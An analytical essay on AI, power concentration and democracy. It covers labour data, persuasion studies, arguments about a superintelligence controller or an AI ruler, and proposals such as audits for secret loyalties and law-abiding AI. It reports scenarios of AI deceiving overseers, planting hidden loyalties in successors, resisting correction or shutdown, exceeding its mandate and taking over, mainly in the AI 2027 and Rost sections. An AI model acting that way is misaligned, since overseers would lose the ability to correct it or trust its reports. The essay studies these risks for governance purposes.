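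Datacenter-bounded AI could affect a large part of the economy because so much valuable work is done on computers. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the core white-collar industries produce more than 40% of US GDP but employ only 20% of workers. If AI did most of the work in those industries, it could produce a large share of national income while four out of five workers kept their jobs.

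Those other workers would still have leverage, and some would have more than before. A government that can replace its economists might still be helpless if electricians, nurses and lorry drivers went on strike. Over time, displaced office workers might compete for those jobs and push down pay. But labour would not lose all its leverage without capable robots, and until they arrive the police and the army will also need people.

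### Office jobs in 2026

The US economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI heavily, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

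This matches Drago and Laine's April 2025 prediction that companies would first stop hiring juniors. But higher interest rates can have the same effect, and so can the pandemic hiring boom, which left many companies with more staff than they needed. The report mentions both. It also compares employment with an old trend, which can show that jobs are missing but not why. According to Axios, employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can hardly have caused the start of the decline.

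RAISE US has a stake in how AI affects jobs. It has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its work matters most if AI displaces people.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, compared occupations whose workers use Anthropic's Claude for much of their work with occupations whose workers use it less, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, it instead found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavy-use group. The lowest-paid quarter of workers saw a 10.7% decline, while top earners saw no significant change. The data end in 2025, so the study can't rule out job losses in 2026.

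Lower wages reduce workers' leverage even if nobody loses a job, but so far the amounts are small. Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year, or about 0.16% of the roughly $18 trillion that US workers earn. Even if AI caused the whole white-collar shortfall, that would be only 4.5% of the jobs the old trend predicted. These may be early signs of this loss of leverage, but American governments still depend overwhelmingly on people who work.

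### Can AI change what voters want?

Voters also lose control if someone else can decide what they believe. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute with 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

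The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top performer in each skilled group won £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved (points) | AI's additional change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
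| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it did no better than they did.

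These are large effects, but the participants had agreed to a conversation and nobody was arguing the other side. In an election, several parties could use equally good AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. The danger to democracy is greater if one group has much better systems than its opponents or controls the assistant that most people use.

Such an assistant might slant its answers for years without its users noticing, and a study of 14-minute conversations can't show how well that would work. The study measures whether AI can change what voters want, so it doesn't test the theory of leverage, which is about whether a government would still have to care what they want.

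### The case for liberal institutions

Goldstein and Salib think that markets and democracy can cope with these changes, and they compare people who now predict disempowerment to Karl Marx. Marx saw that industrial capitalism was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that it was heading for a crisis. But wages rose enormously, and voters created the welfare state. Marx could not have foreseen how liberal societies would adapt, and Goldstein and Salib think today's pessimists may be unable to foresee it either.

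The comparison is a useful warning against assuming a trend will continue forever. But nineteenth-century factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments feared revolution. If Carvalho is right about why the welfare state exists, AI threatens part of what saved liberal societies during industrialization. Those societies also did not always adapt, as Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries when it lost its democracy in 1933.

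Goldstein and Salib also argue that if AI displaces most workers, a majority will demand redistribution, because voters do not want to starve. They add that a leader who needs half the electorate can't buy off so many people with private favours, and has to offer policies that benefit nearly everyone. This is convincing as long as elections are fair and the winner can tax the AI companies. Hadshar largely agrees, so the dispute is over what voters will control apart from their benefits.

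Goldstein and Salib say that redistribution would also keep people in charge of demand. If households receive a large share of the wealth, companies will go on making what people want, even if AI does the work. That answers the worry that the economy might drift away from human needs, provided the share is large enough. It doesn't restore political influence, because people can have plenty of money to spend and still have no say in whether their country goes to war.

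The analogy Drago and Laine draw between governments funded by AI and oil states such as Saudi Arabia is much looser than they suggest. Hazem Beblawi, one of the scholars who developed the idea of the rentier state, applied it only to governments whose rents come mainly from abroad and take few people to collect. A government that taxes AI companies at home still depends on the citizens who own them, and those owners could refuse to pay or stop production.

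Still, the leading American AI companies sell to the whole world and employ few people, so a government that relied on their taxes might come fairly close to Beblawi's definition. The ability to withhold those taxes also gives leverage to the companies' owners rather than the public, and if there are only a few hundred owners, the government has to listen to only a few hundred people.

Goldstein and Salib argue that narrow ownership may not matter. If one company owned all the AI, a majority could easily vote to tax it heavily or take it over, because almost nobody would lose from doing so. This is plausible while the state is stronger than the company. But the company could threaten to build its next datacenters abroad, spend heavily on elections, or cut off services that the government needs. The argument therefore works well for datacenter-bounded AI, but less well if a company commands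 the resources of a major state.

Finally, they doubt that human labour will become worthless. Suppose an hour of computing could either replace a teacher or earn $500 designing drugs. Hiring a human teacher would be cheaper at any hourly wage below $500, even if the AI taught better. People could earn more as AI became more valuable, but only while computing was scarce. If suppliers could add as much computing as anyone wanted for $2 an hour, the teacher's wage could not stay far above $2 unless parents would pay extra for a human. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could rise or fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so a few years of rising wages would not show that human labour will keep its value.

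### Shares instead of wages

If people can no longer earn a living by working, they might live on income from owning part of the AI economy. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, since people can invest some of the money they receive. The state would then depend on taxes from millions of owners, much as it now does on taxes from workers.

Shares would give people income and some legal rights, but less leverage than their labour does. A government can freeze or confiscate shares by changing a register. Millions of small shareholders would also struggle to stop production together, whereas workers can do so by staying at home. A national fund like Norway's avoids some practical problems of giving shares to everyone, but the government controls the fund, so citizens' only leverage over it is their votes.

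Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather keep people in work, and according to Irwin and Brown, he wants the government to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Carers can cause a government serious trouble by going on strike, which people who live on cash payments cannot do. But the government would be paying carers with money from AI companies, so a strike would disrupt a service without reducing the government's income. Carers would also lose this leverage if robots became good at their work.

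### How long can institutions last?

Perhaps democracies will keep listening to their citizens out of habit and conviction. Norway's democracy has survived more than fifty years of oil wealth, and most democracies long ago gave the vote to people who paid little tax and had no weapons. Goldstein and Salib add that voters can correct mistakes without understanding policy, simply by noticing that things are going badly and voting the government out. This is a strength of democracy, but it may not help in a future like the one Hadshar describes, where voters are getting richer and see little to complain about.

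Drago and Laine think incentives eventually prevail. Their example is bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Cheaper iron later armed much larger armies, and power spread. These changes took a very long time, however, and much else changed along with the weapons, so the example is weak evidence of how long a modern constitution could resist such incentives.

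Qureshi mentions the writer Anton Leicht's idea that the first leaders of an automated country might go on sharing wealth and power because they thought it was right, having grown up when everyone's work mattered. A generation later, their successors might wonder why they should. This is speculation, but if it is correct, a democracy could be healthy after its first decade of automation and still be in danger.

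## Whether democracy can govern AI stronger than any nation

Democracy would depend even more on habit and conviction if someone controlled AI that could defeat every state. That would end the balance in which no single actor can defeat all the others, so no strike, sanction or army could force that person to respect an election. In April 2026 the writer Michael Dickens argued that superintelligence would end liberal democracy "by strong default", even if it did what its controllers wanted.

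### Democracy by permission

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no bad actor can do too much damage alone.
2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including an army.
3. Unless AI progresses slowly and many people control it at every stage, one controller will get there before anyone else can resist.
4. Democracy will then survive only if that controller allows it to.
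5. That is in effect a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the AI.

Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI defeats any soldiers the president sends to capture the datacenters, and DARPA can refuse if Congress orders it to hand the system over.

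AI stronger than any nation can, by definition, defeat all opposition. People disagree about whether only one controller would have it, and whether living under someone who could end democracy is the same as living under a dictator.

On the second point, the number of people whose permission democracy needs matters at least as much as the strength of their weapons. The US armed forces could defeat Congress, so American democracy already exists by permission of people with weapons. But about 1.3 million of them are on active duty, and a general who wanted to close Congress would have to persuade a great many. Dickens's argument requires that number to be small, and there are some reasons to expect it to be, since the best models run on supercomputers, each generation costs more, and developers have strong incentives not to share them.

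### Rivals, occupations and refusals

One reader replied that "strong default" overstates the case, and expected a messy, contested outcome that would preserve more democracy than Dickens fears. The reader pointed out that dozens of serious developers are racing in countries that distrust one another. The objection holds even if AI supplies all the administrators and soldiers, because a rival's robots can resist as well as its troops can. It fails if one competitor's lead becomes too large to close, which is most likely when AI progress is fastest. Rivalry between countries also does little to protect democracy within them, since three powers with obedient robot armies could keep the peace for a century without holding a free election.

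Military superiority often fails to produce political control, for reasons that AI might remove. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not establish stable governments there. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, which turned many voters against the war, and the Soviet Union and China armed the other side. In Afghanistan, the United States relied on a local army and civil service that collapsed in 2021 as American forces left. A country with robot soldiers and AI officials would not have grieving military families or officials who flee. If it were also stronger than all other countries combined, no great power could arm the resistance effectively.

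The controller might also want less than the United States did. The United States hoped for friendly governments that could run themselves, which requires many people to cooperate willingly. A dictator who wanted only to prevent any challenge could tolerate a sullen population and a badly run country.

Rulers need cooperation, and people inside organisations often leak, sabotage or defect when their leaders try to seize power. This obstacle to any coup would matter little once machines did the work of government, but it would matter considerably before then, when the head of DARPA's programme would still need colleagues to keep quiet.

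Nuclear weapons offer a more hopeful precedent. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it did not use its monopoly to rule the world. However, the monopoly lasted only four years, and nuclear weapons can't do the daily work of governing, whereas AI could collect taxes, read mail and police the streets.

The disagreement is partly about what "superintelligence" means. The reader grants that Dickens might be right about a "god-like" system with more resources than the whole United States, but thinks such a system would take 5 to 15 years to arrive even on aggressive timelines, leaving societies time to adapt. A country of geniuses in a datacenter would come sooner but would still need its host's electricity and workers. These are fair limits on the argument, but 5 to 15 years is a short time for a legislature to adapt when it does not yet know what it is adapting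 to.

### Who gives the orders in *AI 2027*

"Whoever controls the AI" could mean an AI, one person or a committee. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is more specific. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain until late 2027, when its staff find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings.

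In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the company and the government come to rely on the successor's advice. Officials still sign the orders, but an AI with its own aims supplies their information and options. In 2030 AI kills nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the few survivors. The assumption that AI obeys people does not hold in this ending, so it is of little use for understanding human dictators. It does usefully illustrate how officials can keep all their formal powers while no longer making the real decisions.

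In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes eight to two to stop and reassess. OpenBrain builds new models whose reasoning people can read, and the committee ends up with a superintelligence that obeys it. The United States holds its 2028 election. Around 2030, AI systems help bring about a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections, and countries join a world government that Washington clearly controls.

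The second ending is far better, but American voters never choose the committee that gives the orders. They elect a president who can influence its membership, but whose authority over it lasts only as long as the people with access to the AI respect it. Voters also have no part in the committee vote that separates the two endings. In the race ending, the vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds.

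AI Futures Project seems to have become less comfortable with the slowdown ending, the happier one in *AI 2027*. *Our first project*, which announced the scenario, described that ending as "utopia (sort of)". The 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, summarises the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which presumably makes the slowdown ending a case of the latter.

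AI Futures Project clarified in November 2025 that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI when it published its earlier scenario, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. Developers would make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Much of the remedy is therefore to prevent anyone from having a long lead, rather than to find better people for the committee.

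### The kindly master

Dickens calls the arrangement a dictatorship. But if the committee is benevolent and never rigs an election, censors a newspaper or ignores a court, its citizens may seem free and the label may seem wrong.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in your life arbitrarily, or without being subject to your control. Someone who has that power dominates you even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped but is still unfree, because every comfort depends on the master's mood. One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but nineteenth-century law lets him stop whenever he likes, so she has to keep him happy.

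Citizens under a benevolent controller would be in much the same position. They could sue the government and win, but only if the controller chose to let the judgment stand. Even without threats, this power would affect how people behave. A newspaper editor who knew that one committee could close every newspaper in the world would probably hesitate to investigate its members. That editor would fail Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom, which is whether people can look others in the eye without fear or deference, even if nobody had ever censored the paper.

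Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone has the capacity to interfere. On this view, citizens lose almost no freedom if the controller will almost certainly never interfere. But such a low probability is hard to sustain over generations. If each new controller independently had a 95% chance of being benevolent, the chance that the first 14 were all benevolent would be just under half (0.95^14 = 0.49). Even someone who rejects Pettit's definition therefore has good reason to want rights that do not depend on every controller being benevolent.

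Thomas Simpson raises a different objection. He argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of your neighbours could always overpower you together, whatever the law said. That seems right, but it is a reason to treat domination as a matter of degree. Your neighbours would first have to organise, and any of them could refuse or warn you, whereas the controller of a superintelligence would need nobody else's help.

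Republicans in this philosophical sense usually respond to domination by narrowing an institution's mandate, strengthening its overseers or replacing its officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that such reforms do not address domination that comes from a gap in capability. A parliament can rewrite the committee's charter, but the committee will still be able to defeat the parliament.

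### The case for an AI ruler

If any human controller would dominate everyone else, perhaps the AI itself should be in charge. Some thoughtful people defend this idea with serious arguments, although it sounds like science fiction.

If power over everybody is going to exist, one argument for giving it to an AI is that the alternative may be worse, because people with unchecked power have a terrible record. An AI has no children to enrich and need not fear losing office. Its designers might be able to train it to refuse any order that would violate civil liberties, and they might be able to prove to everyone that they had done so. Dickens regards this as one of only two ways liberal democracy could survive superintelligence. The other is the slow and widely shared development in his third premise.

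*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), describes another argument, based on results. Proponents think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical not to let it. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use instead of driving themselves once statistics show the cars are safer.

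Rule by AI has a respectable philosophical basis. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. You follow a good doctor's instructions because you want to be well, even if you don't understand the biochemistry. If a superintelligence could help people achieve their own aims far better than any parliament, Raz's theory might support obeying it. Rost, who is critical of rule by AI, calls good outcomes the strongest argument for it.

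Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, goes further. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and that they might simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent.

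The comparison with cars works when people agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so statistics can settle which driver to trust. But much of politics consists of choosing the goals, and statistics can't settle whether a country should tax its pensioners to pay for schools, or how much privacy it should give up to catch more criminals.

Dickens acknowledges that an AI that protected democracy would also have to resist being changed. Otherwise, its controllers could retrain it to accept a coup. But then nobody could correct a mistake in how its designers defined democracy, and it might block a future system of government that nearly everybody preferred. A few people would also still choose how to train it initially. Dickens hopes that the law could make them train it openly, and steer it towards democratic values, before they became too powerful to regulate, but he does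 not claim to know how such laws would work.

### Barak's case for checks and balances

Boaz Barak, who teaches at Harvard and works on AI safety, argued against a benevolent AI ruler in *All Watched Over* in July 2026. He was responding partly to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei suggests that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei offers this as one possibility and says he is deeply uncertain. Barak thinks such a system would make AI a parent who rewards and punishes its human children, which he considers rather close to a benevolent dictator.

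Barak's main argument is that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI, because a model's good personality is no substitute for a democratic process. He credits checks and balances for America's 250 years of success, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He also distrusts the idea that safety requires putting one government, one careful company or one aligned AI in charge. He thinks people have given up too much freedom in response to real threats before, citing Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and the terrorists the National Security Agency was dealing with when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance.

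The argument is strong against anyone who thinks the right values are enough, and it applies equally to a benevolent committee. It is weaker on how to avoid the problem. Barak's model is the Californian hackers who wanted small, cheap computers instead of IBM's giant machines, and whose movement led to the Apple II. He admits that AI is moving towards bigger and more expensive systems, and that concentrated power could be the "default path". As he says, legislators can choose otherwise, but they would have to act before anyone becomes powerful enough to ignore them, and while the economics of the technology favour concentration.

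### Checks that depend on understanding

Barak assumes that people can keep checking a system far more intelligent than they are. Rost examines that assumption in an April 2026 paper, using a favourable case in which a superintelligence sincerely tries to carry out a limited task, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty. In this case, democratic governments keep every power they have not delegated, they can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and the arrangement lapses unless they renew it. Rost then applies six tests, most of them from political theory.

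| Test | What it requires | Main difficulty with a superintelligence | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for a decision | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | New political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand answers and impose penalties | They can't judge the answers | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it chose to | Technical progress, though this is contested |
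| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | It does almost everything better, so its task keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it fails | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

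Rost regards the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they result from the arrangement itself rather than from today's technology.

The failure of legitimacy depends on a distinction between reasoning people cannot see and reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The program is fairly simple, but its developer treats its workings as a trade secret. Better tools or a court order could solve that kind of problem. But if a superintelligence is useful because it thinks in ways humans can't, no amount of disclosure would let citizens judge its reasons.

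Rost claims that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together with a superintelligence. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation has met the target and appoint someone else. To oversee a superintelligence, people would need to understand its explanations, judge its performance and recognise when to contest a decision. If they are not clever enough to do one of these, they probably cannot do the others. They also could not safely rely on results alone, because the AI might shape the statistics they used to judge it.

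An obvious objection is that Rost decided the result in advance by applying tests from democratic theory to something that by definition exceeds all humans. Rost replies that the tests do not simply condemn everything, because they give mixed results for human institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to an AI. The failure of legitimacy still follows almost directly from how Rost defines the system.

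The assumption that people could not follow the AI's reasoning may also be too pessimistic. A mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found, and an AI might be able to justify some policies in terms that ordinary people understand. Other AI systems could look for errors in its explanations. Rost accepts that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, and that this would change parts of the analysis. But citizens would have to trust the checkers, and a disagreement between two superintelligences might be as hard to judge as a decision by one.

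### Advice, delegation and transfer

People who argue about "handing over" decisions to AI can mean three different things. When AI only advises, people still make the decision. Under revocable delegation, the AI decides within limits, and people can take the power back. Under irrevocable transfer, people can't take it back even if they all want to.

Courts already rely on the difference between advice and decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores but may not let them determine a sentence. Judges can follow that rule because they can disagree with COMPAS, which later research found predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers. Overruling an AI that had been right a thousand times would be much harder. An official who did so and turned out to be wrong might lose their job, so most would soon approve whatever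 the AI recommended.

Democracies also delegate many decisions, often with good results. Independent central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Rome's Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, though only for six months. According to the traditional account, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Legislators can still change a central bank's mandate, and Cincinnatus lived among people who could have acted against him if he had stayed in office.

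The legal power to revoke an AI's authority is of little use, however, once people can't manage without the AI. Rost describes three ways an AI's remit might grow that far. Legislatures could keep giving it more work because it had done the last job well. It could exceed its mandate in a pandemic or financial crisis, and people might approve afterwards because it had saved them. Or its work could extend into other subjects because they were tied up with its own, as trade and defence are with energy policy. Each step might be lawful and even popular, but after 30 years there might be nobody left who knew how to run the economy without the AI, and voters would then have made an irrevocable transfer of power without ever deciding to.

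A deliberate transfer is much harder to justify than either of the others. Alexander's version requires people to satisfy themselves beforehand that the AI is aligned, but no test run while they can still correct it can fully show how it will behave once they can't. Consent is also a problem. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom does not allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it. Even someone who rejects that argument would have to explain how one generation could consent for all later ones.

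### The dispute of November 2026

Until autumn 2026, this was mostly a topic for philosophers and AI researchers. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thought people in the industry shared a sense that this was inevitable, not a belief that it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November. A few days earlier, Teslo had written about "handoverism" and described an employee of a big AI company who calmly expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He did not want this, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

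On 25 November Mills reported that some of Anthropic's employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Executives at other companies were already distancing themselves from such ideas. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted people to have agency over the future.

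Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he insisted legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, where he thinks more automation is often desirable.

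Commentators disagree about whether the denial fits Amodei's record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval.

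Most of the remarks Mills quotes are about delegation. Amodei said in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Neither remark implies that people could never take the power back. The passage about AI distributing resources is harder to dismiss as automation of a task, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. Still, it was one speculation in a long essay, and he suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The evidence of support for an irrevocable transfer is therefore stronger for some of his employees than for Amodei, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

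Commercial rivalry makes the public statements hard to interpret. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and on the day of the dispute its shares fell below their opening-day price, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for praising human control without building anything different. That seems fair, since all of these companies are automating more and more of what people do. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about government by AI, as Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports.

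The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that the debate starts too late, because a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In February 2026 Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into those principles, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that he might support "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratic governments and that it would take years, though he also thinks a country of geniuses could exist as soon as 2027.

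The mismatch in those dates is Lovely's best point. If the AI arrives first, governments will be asking for a share of control from someone who may no longer need to give it. Lovely's claim that Amodei would never fully subordinate himself to any government is less persuasive, since Anthropic withdrew its best models in June when the Commerce Department told it to. Amodei's reluctance to give one government sole control is also reasonable, because a president could abuse the technology just as a company could. Lovely also assumes that voters would reject AI that could replace their labour. They might, but a public that expected cures for cancer and a generous income could vote for it.

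Mowshowitz dislikes handing over control as much as Lovely does, but thinks the companies have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse or would soon fail, including Barak's more recent proposal to use AI to monitor AI and keep people in control. Barak himself expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, and does not know how to enforce the limit on the speed of progress that his proposal needs. The only way Mowshowitz knows to avoid a handover without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Voters may or may not want that, but if they decide before anyone has such a system, they will still be able to enforce their decision.

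## Which safeguards work at which level of capability

Most proposals for keeping AI under democratic control rely on somebody who can punish companies or officials for ignoring them. Courts and police can do that while AI is datacenter-bounded. Once a controller commands the means of a major state, punishment becomes difficult, and a safeguard helps mainly if it is already in place, for example in the AI's training or in how an army bought its robots. Nobody could punish the controller of AI beyond any nation, so people could rely only on safeguards that the AI itself carries out, or on having already stopped any single controller from getting such a system.

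### AI that obeys the law

Cotra wants governments to make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. An outside body would check that companies complied. Forethought adds that developers should write such rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments.

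Requiring AI systems to obey the law leaves a gap, because some preparations for a coup may be legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI systems that work as engineers to follow any lawful instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity. If the chief executive asks the AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, they will do so, provided no law forbids it. Forethought therefore wants a rule that AI systems doing AI research must refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. A legislature could also make planting a secret loyalty a crime, so that the general duty to obey the law would cover it.

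Designing robot soldiers to refuse illegal orders protects much better against a sudden coup than a slow one. A robot soldier can recognise that an order to arrest the opposition is illegal. But if a president persuades the legislature to pass bad laws and the courts to uphold them, the robot can do little to stop it, and might enforce those laws more thoroughly than any human police force.

Each company now decides what its models will refuse. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, a political economist calls Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's equivalent serious intellectual work, but objects that the company that writes the rules also interprets and enforces them, and can rewrite them at any time. A legislature could change this arrangement while AI is datacenter-bounded, because it can fine a company or ban it from selling models that fail an inspection.

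With nation-scale AI, a rule already built into the army's robots could matter more than any fine, but someone would have to stop whoever controls the robots from retraining them. Forethought recommends security strong enough to prevent even senior executives from accessing versions of a model without safeguards. If AI became more capable than any nation, law-abiding AI might be the last protection people had, but only while its controller could not retrain it.

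### Audits and rival suppliers

A government that relies on law-abiding AI needs to check for secret loyalties. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Behavioural tests can miss a secret loyalty, but planting one may leave traces in the data or the code.

A government can demand a company's records without a new law, because its army can refuse to buy robots from a company that won't open them. Repeated audits would also help. If five audits each had an even chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model, and their failures were independent, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). But auditors who use the same methods tend to miss the same things, and if the company has far better AI than they do, a hundred audits might find nothing. Audits therefore have to begin while auditors can still understand the models.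 They also have to cover every generation, because one model can pass a loyalty on to the next.

Buying military AI from several companies gives some protection even when an audit fails. Forethought recommends that armed forces do this, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature can enforce both rules through the budget.

Dividing the robots equally among three suppliers would not be enough. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed in their barracks, so a company that had built a secret loyalty into a third of the army's robots could win if the rest merely refused to join in. If the other robots are the ones expected to resist, their designers must decide in advance when a robot may fight units of its own army without an order from the commander-in-chief, which would be a frightening instruction to write. Keeping some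 human units near the capital may be a safer way to get similar protection.

The suppliers also have to be independent and roughly equal. Cotra expects companies to train military AI in broadly similar ways, and two contractors might build on the same model. If one company pulls far ahead during a software explosion, the army will have to choose between relying on that company and using inferior robots. Neither audits nor rival suppliers help against a president if every supplier has openly agreed to obey him or her.

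### Selling the models a company uses itself

Cotra's other proposal aims to reduce a company's lead by requiring it to sell anyone access to the models it uses internally. Its rivals, the army and private watchdogs could then use AI as good as the company's own. They would also find out how good it was, which would make a software explosion much harder to hide.

The company could still keep an advantage by charging a price that nobody would pay, or by selling a few thousand copies while running millions itself, so a regulator would have to control prices and quantities as well. Delays in selling each model would also give the company an advantage. If software efficiency doubled every week, a company that took four weeks to prepare each model for sale would always have software about 16 times as efficient as its customers' software.

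The rule can also conflict with safety. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. Under the rule, the company would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. Forethought's milder version, in which a company shares its capabilities with several independent groups, would have allowed something like Anthropic's list, though it would be better if someone other than Anthropic chose the organisations.

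A regulator can enforce either version only if it knows which models a company is running. It can feasibly find this out when the company is limited by its datacenters and has thousands of employees who might report a violation. A company with the means of a major state could refuse to comply, and a company with AI more capable than any nation would sell only what it wanted to.

### Congress and the courts

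If a government controls the best AI, the executive branch will usually get it first, since it runs the army and most of the civil service. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes, more ambitiously, that Congress should approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves the president's choice of senior officials.

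One AI system might replace thousands of soldiers or civil servants who could have refused an order. The US Senate votes on ambassadors to very small countries, so a vote on such a system does not seem excessive. The vote would also take place before the system was in use, while the people the system would replace could still testify against it.
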